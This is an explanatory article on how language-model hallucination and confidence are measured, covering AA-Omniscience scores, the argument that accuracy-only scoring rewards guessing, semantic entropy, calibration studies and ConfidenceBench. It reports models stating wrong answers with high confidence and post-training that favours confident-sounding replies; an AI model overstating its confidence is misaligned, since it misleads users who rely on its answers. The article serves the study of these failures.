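The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among answers that were not right.

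In November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. The highest accuracy was 39%. Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026 and cut it to 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that no longer distinguished between models, as well as the 600 questions it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones.

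The latest table, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, describes the index as a net score. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so the difference between 4.8 and 54 is not a measured gain. But most models score lower on the new version, so an easier test doesn't explain the higher scores at the top.

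The next table shows the results per hundred questions for two models from each version. Artificial Analysis published some of these figures, including Claude 4.1 Opus's 48%, which comes from *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The rest are approximate and calculated from the formulas. "Neither" covers partly correct answers and questions not attempted.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Index or net score |
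|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 2026 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 2026 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the new version, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two thirds of the time instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right but seldom gives a wrong answer. A model can do well on accuracy and badly on hallucination rate because the hallucination rate counts only the questions it didn't get right, and measures how often it answered those wrongly instead of declining.

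The hallucination rate is easily mistaken for the chance that an answer is wrong, which can be much lower or higher. Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 69%, but of the answers it got clearly right or clearly wrong, only 22 in 90, or about 24%, were wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26% in 2025, but its accuracy was 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. About 58% of its clear answers were wrong, slightly more than for GPT-5. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know this share, which can't be worked out from the accuracy or the hallucination rate alone.

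These percentages also describe deliberately hard questions. Jackson and colleagues used the results of current models to choose the questions, so a model's error rate on everyday ones may be far lower. The questions are all in English, many of the sources are American or British, and GPT-5 helped write the questions, which may favour related models. Each model answered each question only once. The results are therefore better for comparing models over thousands of questions than for showing that a model knows any particular fact.

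### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most popular tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue, in a 2025 preprint published in *Nature* in 2026, that this rewards guessing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average, while abstaining is worth nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, the grading scale may place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Developers also use test scores to choose training data and to decide between models, so the incentive to guess affects more than tuning.

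Accuracy alone can be a misleading way to compare what two models know, because one may decline to answer more often than the other. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the other 63.2%. But when the instructions told both models that only right answers would earn credit, and that they should therefore make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

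The extra guesses suggest that GPT-5-mini had been declining the right questions. It attempted about 62 more questions in every hundred and got about six more right, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it was free to decline. The comparison also shows that a model's accuracy depends on its instructions as well as its knowledge, since the same model scored 16% when it was free to decline and nearly 22% when it guessed more often.

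An old remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)L$$

from answering. This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the test should therefore set the penalty at

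$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At 75%, answering and abstaining both have an expected score of 0.

AA-Omniscience deducts one point per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The penalty can change which model looks best. If the test deducted three points instead, the answers in the table would give Claude Fable 5.1 a score close to zero and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 would lead by about nine points. But neither model was told of a three-point penalty, and either might have answered fewer questions if it had been.

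Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried reducing errors by having a model answer twice and abstain if it judged the answers inconsistent. Without a stated rubric, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when the researchers deducted a point for each error. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method even though it removed many errors.

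With an open rubric, the method helped all four models at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The models were overconfident even when told the penalty for an error. They generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the method, all four had negative scores at penalties of three and nine points, so each would have done better by declining every question.

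### Facts that appear only once

Scoring rules can explain why models still guess after post-training, but base models also make things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that this would happen even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument begins by using a language model as a classifier. Take the claim that a certain person's birthday is 14 March. For each person there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the classifier calls a date true if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. They prove that

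$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in classifying} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The classifier's test is half true claims and half random false ones. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and *δ* measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the classifier's threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is therefore wrong about every true claim, which gives it an error rate of 1/2. Doubling that gives 1, which is close to the 364/365 chance that a date picked at random is wrong.

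A method devised by Alan Turing can be used to estimate how often a model will meet a birthday it has never seen. If a naturalist catches 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, the share of birthday facts that appear exactly once in the training text is an estimate of how often further questions from the same source will concern birthdays that are not in the text. This is the reasoning behind the earlier rule that a base model should get at least about that share of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is slightly lower, because it subtracts 2/364, *δ* and a term that shrinks as the training text grows.

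Kalai and colleagues also show that a suitable algorithm could keep errors to roughly the same share, so nobody can raise the bound much. They cite follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship. The mathematics relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that facts are independent and each has only one wording.

An outsider can't apply the bound to a model whose training text is undisclosed. Counting mentions on the public web is a poor substitute because she doesn't know which pages the developer kept. She can still predict where errors are likely. Every national capital appears many times, so the bound allows an error rate of zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. They are much more likely to be wrong about the date of an obscure treaty or of a death that only one obituary mentions.

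### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models need not always make things up, despite the lower bound, because a model can abstain. The bound applies to base models whose probabilities fit their training text. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no false claims, but it would predict text very badly. Post-training can move a model some way toward this behavior. Kalai and colleagues also say that well-behaved models should be poorly calibrated, meaning that the models' probabilities should no longer match the training text. Such a model could still be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence.

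Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem will not disappear as models improve and search the web, because some questions will always lack an answer that anyone can find, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. As long as tests score only accuracy, a wrong guess on these questions will score no lower than declining to answer.

Made-up book and article references are harder to explain with the theory. Publications tend to be mentioned in many places, including their authors' web pages and other people's reference lists, so not many should appear only once in the training data. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If so, even an outsider who could count the facts seen only once would underestimate some kinds of error.

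Penalties for wrong answers also cause problems. On the 2025 version of AA-Omniscience, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 37, above models that answered thousands of questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a penalty of half a point might work better. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use in one way, since users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. They add that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged ones such as "I would guess 1687".

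The claim that accuracy scores keep models guessing also rests on indirect evidence. The experiment with four models shows that scoring by accuracy would penalize one way of reducing errors, but not that any developer rejected it for that reason. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained often in 2025, when most popular tests gave no credit for abstaining, which suggests that developers can resist the incentive. Tests for hallucination already exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the main leaderboards outweigh them. That is now less true of at least one leaderboard, the overall index from Artificial Analysis, which gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong answers.

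## Answer probabilities and repeated answers

A graded test records only one answer to each question, not how close the model came to giving another. One model may give the year 1687 a probability of 0.95, while another gives it 0.4 and spreads the rest over several other years, but both can answer "1687" and earn the same mark. Researchers can tell them apart by reading the probabilities from the output layer, if the developer allows it, or by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, though neither method yet measures the model's confidence in a claim.

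### Words and claims

If someone asks for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. These answers all make the same claim, so the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9, but a researcher who checks only the one-word answer will see 0.5. By that measure, a model that varies its phrasing looks less sure than one that always answers in a single word.

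Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single letter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that base models' probabilities for the letters are often well calibrated.

Keeling and Street show that it is hard to read a model's confidence from its answers to yes-or-no questions. Suppose a researcher asks "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and reads off the probability of "Yes". She has to add the probabilities of "sure" and "absolutely", which would also affirm the claim. The totals for yes-words and no-words still won't sum to 1, because the model gives some probability to irrelevant words such as "Basingstoke". She could keep only the yes-words and no-words and rescale, but that would discard "probably" and "unsure", which do bear on the model's confidence. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "probably"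 has 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. All the numbers may also change if she asks "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" instead.

### Grouping repeated answers by meaning

Counting repeated answers by meaning deals with varied phrasing, and it works on closed models that return only text. Semantic confidence is the share of repeated answers with the same meaning as the most common answer. If a researcher asks a chatbot 20 times when the two principalities signed their treaty, semantic confidence is the share of those 20 answers that give the most common date, however they are worded.

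| Answer | Times given |
|---|---|
| "14 March 1687" | 6 |
| "They signed it on 14 March 1687." | 5 |
| "The treaty dates from 1687." | 3 |
| "14 March 1678" | 3 |
| "They signed it on 14 March 1678." | 1 |
| "14 March 1768" | 2 |

The most common wording makes up only 30% of the answers. If she groups the answers by year, 14 of the 20 agree on 1687, so the semantic confidence is 70%. If she groups them by exact day, the three answers that give only the year form a separate group, and the semantic confidence falls to 55% (11 of 20). She has to decide which differences matter before she can say how confident the model is.

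Twenty answers also give only a rough estimate. If the model answers 1687 exactly 70% of the time in the long run, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so 1687 could easily appear 12 or 16 times in another 20 answers. With 50 answers, the standard error is still about 6 points.

Grouping answers to thousands of questions by hand is impractical, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a language model do it. Their program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", then "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go in the same group. The rule can also separate answers that agree but differ in detail. When they asked a model for the launch date of a digital television service, some answers gave 1 October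 1998 and others only 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method separated these answers and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues used the groups to calculate semantic entropy, a measure that Kuhn and colleagues had introduced in 2023. In its simplest form, if a share *p* of the answers falls in group *c*, then

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

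The entropy is 0 when every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. For the 20 answers about the treaty, grouped by year, it is 0.80. Counting every wording as a different answer would raise it to 1.66 and make the model look much less certain than it is.

The researchers wanted to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked the same question repeatedly about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one. They tested six models on five sets of questions, with ten answers per question. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated from the probabilities of the exact wordings reached 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored within 0.01 of that.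 The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did about as well as the version that uses the network's probabilities, so outsiders can apply the method to closed models.

Several later methods change how the answers are compared. According to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), kernel language entropy replaces all-or-nothing groups with a graph of which answers imply which others. Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, group answers by their distance from one another in a numerical space that represents meaning, and report competitive results. Repeated sampling takes time and money, so Kossen and colleagues trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from the network's internal activity in a single run, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level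 Reward* (2026) proposes training the model itself with rewards, so that the more its answers agree, the more likely they are to be correct.

An AUROC of 0.79 measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. A user can't tell from an entropy of 0.80 how likely the date is to be right. Semantic confidence can be read as a probability, so researchers can at least check whether it is calibrated.

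### Why base models might be calibrated

Pretraining only lowers a model's loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibrated answers should emerge as a by-product.

Suppose a base model is overconfident in a simple way. Whenever its semantic confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right only 60% of the time. There is an easy way to lower the loss: on all these questions, scale down every wording of the most common answer until together they have a probability of 60%, and scale up all other answers to fill the gap. The average loss per question then falls by

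$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

Training is a long search for reductions like this, so the correction should already have been made in a well-trained base model. The same reasoning applies at every other level of confidence, and a model with no such corrections left is calibrated.

However, the network writes one token at a time, and it may have to start shifting probability away from 1687 before it has written any part of a date. To do so, it must predict its own answers, for example that about 70% of them will be 1687. It doesn't need to know the correct date. A model can plausibly make this prediction for a simple factual question, but usually not for a hard mathematics problem, where it has to work through the steps to reach an answer.

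Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss on them, and they prove a version of this result for nearly calibrated models.

They assume, without proof, that base models have already made nearly every correction that is easy for them to learn. They support this with a theorem by Błasiok and colleagues. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then those corrections would not improve the best network in a family of slightly larger ones. Training may not find the best network in any family, so the theorem makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it.

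They also need to show that a model that can predict its own answers can easily learn the correction. They prove only that such a model could carry out the correction with a small addition to its network, provided it can estimate throughout the answer how likely the text so far is to end in the most common answer. Training might never find that addition, so the prediction that base models will be calibrated wherever they can foresee their own answers is a conjecture, supported mainly by experiments.

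### Tests on base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (hard factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after step-by-step reasoning. For each question, the researchers included five examples in the prompt, collected 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped the answers by meaning. They ran more than 650 evaluations in all.

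Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in a word or in a sentence. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A small model can get most questions wrong and still be calibrated if its answers to each question it gets wrong vary widely.

Many post-trained models were overconfident. One comparison covered the base model Mistral 7B, a version trained on example responses, and a version trained further on pairs of responses in which one was preferred. The version trained only on examples remained fairly well calibrated, but the one trained on preferences did not. This fits the theory, because training on examples uses the same loss as pretraining and training on preferences doesn't. This is only one family of models, but the result suggests that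 training on preferences and rewards harms calibration more than training on example responses does.

Step-by-step reasoning made models poorly calibrated on mathematics problems, even base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately. The base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was nearly always right, but often only a modest share of samples gave it. For example, if 11 of 20 samples give the right answer on every problem, semantic confidence is 55% but accuracy is 100%. With step-by-step reasoning, post-trained models were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

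To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers added a small set of weights to base models from the Qwen2.5 family. They trained these weights to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, which answers the original model would give and how often. The original model tended to be well calibrated when these predictions were good, but not when they were poor, as with step-by-step reasoning. The experiment compared 15 combinations of model and answering style on a single set of questions, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't rule out others.

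These results provide little evidence about the products most people use, since nearly all public chatbots are post-trained and many reason before they answer. If a chatbot gives 1687 in 14 of 20 replies, a user can't conclude that the date has a 70% chance of being right, even if 70% would have meant that for a base model. The results also don't cover long answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) leaves open whether the calibration lasts when an answer depends on many linked steps.

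### What the argument assumes about the training data

The theorem about corrections concerns the loss on the test questions, but training lowers the loss on the training text, so the theory strictly covers only models trained on the same kind of data as the test. Nakkiran and colleagues think a base model may behave as if it had been trained that way when questions like those in the test make up a reasonably large part of its training text. The model must also be able to tell such questions from others, because otherwise a correction that helps with obscure treaties would spoil its answers about capital cities.

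An outsider can't check how large that part is if the training data is undisclosed. Suppose only one training text in a million concerns minor seventeenth-century treaties. Removing the overconfidence in the earlier example would lower the loss on those texts by 0.023 on average, but the loss on the whole collection by only about 0.00000002. An improvement that small has very little effect on training, so the model could be calibrated on trivia and badly overconfident about treaties.

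The answers in the training text must also resemble those in the test. The loss compares the model's output with what people wrote, true or not, so if most pages give the same wrong year, that year will get most of the probability. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore expect different results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy does poorly on that test, with an AUROC of 0.58. Wrong answers had only slightly higher entropy than right ones, because models often repeat a misconception with confidence.

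Outsiders can test parts of the argument. With an open-weight model, they can check how well it predicts its own answers, even if they don't know the correct ones. They can also measure calibration on questions whose answers people have already checked. Base models were calibrated on SimpleQA, which is somewhat reassuring because the benchmark was built from questions that earlier models found hard. But applying that result to unchecked questions assumes that training prepared the model equally well for both kinds, and outsiders would need to know what was in the training text to justify that assumption.

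### Why the spread of answers may not be a credence

Even a perfectly calibrated spread of answers might not show what the model believes. Keeling and Street object that the spread depends on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature and the sampling method. Some sampling methods exclude unlikely tokens altogether. Top-*k* sampling chooses only among the *k* most probable tokens, while top-*p* sampling chooses among the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*.

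In the earlier example, the network gave 1687 a probability of 0.6, 1678 a probability of 0.3 and 1768 a probability of 0.1. Changing the temperature moved the share of answers giving 1687 between 47% and 78%. The table shows how top-p sampling affects that share at a temperature of 1.

| Sampling | Share of answers that say 1687 |
|---|---|
| unrestricted | 60% |
| top-p, *p* = 0.8 | 67% |
| top-p, *p* = 0.5 | 100% |

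If a model has a credence about the treaty, that credence presumably lies in the weights, so changing a setting outside the network doesn't change it. At most one of these figures could then equal the credence.

Keeling and Street offer a partial answer. Training typically adjusts the network's probabilities at a temperature of 1, so that setting is not arbitrary. At that temperature, unrestricted sampling (top-p sampling with *p* = 1) draws each token with the probability the network assigns it, so these settings add no distortion of their own. The case for them is clearest for base models, since post-training may have shifted the probabilities towards outputs that earned a reward.

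Published studies don't all follow this advice. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. Farquhar and colleagues did too, but with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, and they report that their method wasn't particularly sensitive to such details. That claim is more plausible for discrimination than for calibration. A lower temperature can raise agreement on every question and leave the questions in much the same order, but it will change a calibrated 70% to a different number.

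Researchers can also use this dependence by looking for the temperature at which a model's confidence best matches its accuracy on questions with known answers, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes. The resulting confidence may be useful, but because researchers fitted it to the known answers, its calibration is only weak evidence that the model already had that credence.

Keeling and Street know of no account that explains why the spread of a model's answers should track its credence, even when the settings don't distort that spread. A person who is 70% sure of a date will probably give that date every time she is asked and add that she isn't certain, rather than give a different date in three of ten replies.

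The theory from Nakkiran and colleagues partly fills this gap by giving a reason why the spread of a base model's answers should match its accuracy. It also suggests that the network can predict that spread before it writes. But the spread can match accuracy without being a credence, as the table of past rainfall showed, and a prediction about which words will follow need not be a degree of belief about a treaty. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) more cautiously sets out conditions under which a model's answers can serve as an estimate of a probability. One condition is that researchers compare the answers with a probability they have specified independently. They can specify one in a controlled experiment, but nobody has one for the date of a forgotten treaty.

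### When every answer repeats the same mistake

Counting answers can reveal an error only if the answers differ. If a model learned the wrong date from a page and now gives that date every time, its semantic confidence is 100% and its semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method is not meant to detect such errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They took a model's answer to each question at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing. Across Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. As models improve, a growing share of their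 remaining errors may therefore be ones that repeating the question can't expose.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the researchers had selected errors with no variation. Some of the right answers did vary, so entropy could even be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The more informative result is that answer probabilities also did worse, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.63 on self-consistent errors and between 0.65 and 0.86 on the rest.

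*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), a larger study, found high agreement on many wrong answers. It used 265,000 answers that students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question, at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers were the same in 77% of cases, and that shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed less often but were about as accurate.

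The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions, and again the larger model had higher agreement but was no more accurate. Some of the agreement may reflect a preference for an option's position, such as the first in the list, since agreement weakened when the options were shuffled.

Reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the larger model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the rate rose from 30% without reasoning to 49% with it, and it rose in all ten comparisons of model and test. Reasoning also made the models more accurate.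 In the smaller model, a high answer probability pointed to a right answer without reasoning but to a wrong one with it.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) works out how much agreement is enough to rule out a shared mistake. If no single wrong answer receives more than half of the probability that goes to wrong answers, no wrong answer can exceed 50% overall, so any answer above 50% must be right. If no wrong answer receives more than a third, any answer above a third must be right. But if all the errors fall on one wrong answer, no level of agreement short of 100% is a guarantee. In the paper's experiments, when the most common answer was wrong, it typically held between two thirds and three quarters of the probability given to wrong answers. The guarantee would then require agreement above roughly 67% to 75%. A user who doesn't know the right answer can't tell how the errors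 are distributed on her own question.

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one Qwen model had made a self-consistent error. But in an exploratory check, Ding found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain. If two chatbots both date the treaty to 1678, they may have learned the date from independent sources or from the same faulty page, and a user who can't see either model's training text has no direct way to tell which.

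## The confidence that models state

A simpler method than repeating a question is to ask the chatbot how sure it is. Its reply, in words or numbers, is its stated confidence, such as "90%" for the date of the treaty. This works on any chatbot and takes only one reply. It might even catch some mistakes that repetition can't, because a model could give the same wrong date every time and still say that it isn't sure.

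### How researchers ask for it

Most researchers ask the model for an answer and a probability in the same reply. Some supply an answer and ask how likely it is to be right. In a version of this called P(True), the researcher asks whether a proposed answer is true and reads the probability that the model gives to "True", which requires access to the output probabilities. Others ask the model, before it answers, how likely it is to get the question right.

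Early results were encouraging. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. Its stated confidence was well calibrated on problems like those in training and moderately well calibrated on others. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and found that large models could judge their own answers fairly well. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, which worked less well on new kinds of questions. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that the confidence stated by chatbots trained with human feedback was usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling their answers.

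Later studies were less favourable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites work by Ni and colleagues, who found that answer probabilities were a better guide than stated confidence on less common questions. It also cites Xiong and colleagues, who found the same for agreement among repeated answers. Xiong and colleagues also found that models often overstate their confidence. According to *Position* (2026), reinforcement learning can worsen calibration further.

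The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model states. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, took two models' answers to 100 trivia questions and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The answers stayed the same, but the stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. With the new wording, a user who trusts only answers with at least 80% confidence would have made the opposite decision on 4% to 9% of the answers.

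### Self-assessment or imitation

A model's stated confidence of 90% is self-assessment if it depends on something in the network that bears on whether the answer is right, such as how strongly the network favours the year it gives over other years. It is imitation if the model produces that number because people tend to write such numbers in similar contexts. People who give an exact date usually sound sure of it, so a model that imitates them will also sound sure of exact dates it has made up. Post-training can increase this overconfidence if raters prefer confident replies.

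A model's stated confidence can reflect both patterns in people's writing and an assessment of its own answer. A model may have learned from that writing that questions about capital cities are easy and questions about forgotten treaties are hard, and so state 95% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures might discriminate quite well between its right and wrong answers, but someone could have given the same figures after reading only the questions. Good discrimination alone therefore doesn't show that a model is assessing its own answers.

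Meyer and colleagues found that the confidence models stated along with their answers separated correct answers from incorrect ones very well. Its AUROC was 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. However, the models made only nine and eight errors, so a few questions could change these figures a great deal.

Changing the answer while keeping the question fixed is a more direct test. Kim and Kang put an answer into a model's reply and let the model write only the probability. The answer was either correct or a wrong one that another model had given to the same question. Stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. It also changed with how a correct answer was written, and tended to be higher for the model's own wrong answers.

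That last result suggests that the number does contain some information about which answer the model prefers. But a model's preference for its own answer is not much help in finding its mistakes. The main experiments used open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may judge supplied answers better.

*Position* treats calibration as a kind of self-description, but points out that a model can't work out for itself how often it is right, because someone has to compare its answers with the truth. Without the results of that comparison, a model can at best report how firmly it favours an answer.

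### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, tests the stated confidence of 15 commercial models. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and 50 questions of each type:

- Spatial questions describe physical situations. In one, somebody puts a marble into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table, and the model has to say where the marble is.
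- Mathematics questions need several exact steps, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result.
- Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*.
- Unknowable questions concern facts that hardly anyone could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

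The first author wrote all the questions without help from a language model and has kept them private so they don't end up in training data. The models were prompted to give an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100, and were told that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. Each model answered the full set three times. One human volunteer answered it once, with internet access and one minute per question.

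The table gives the results for the two best models, the volunteer and the five worst models. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the Brier score each would have had by stating its overall accuracy as the confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
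| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The five worst models all scored above 0.1875, where lower is better and 0.1875 is the expected score for picking options at random and stating 25% confidence every time. Yet they got between 55% and 69% of the questions right, far more than a random guesser would. The guesser scores better because it never states more than 25% confidence, while these models lost more by being confident when they were wrong than they gained by being right.

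The last column is a fairer test of whether a model's confidence was useful. Compared with stating a constant figure, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about the same, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the high ones were often attached to wrong answers.

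Of the two leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 gained more from varying its confidence. Its score improved by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so Gemini's result owes more to its accuracy. The volunteer's score improved by 0.103, more than any model's.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right far more than a quarter of the time. The volunteer got 28% right. The models may have identified the more likely options, for example because some colours are more common for kiosks, without raising their confidence to match. A model that gets half of such questions right has a Brier score of about 0.31 if it states 25% and 0.25 if it states 50%.

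The prompt may partly explain this, because it defined 25 as guessing at random, and a model that recognised a question as unanswerable could have copied that number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues accept that stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions. They consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses.

With only 200 questions, small differences between models mean little. A model that correctly answers half of the 50 questions in one category has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The three runs show how much results vary when a model sees the same questions again, but not how much they would vary with new questions. GPT-5, for instance, scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Some extra reasoning probably helped, but the test can't show whether the standard setting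 is better than the high one.

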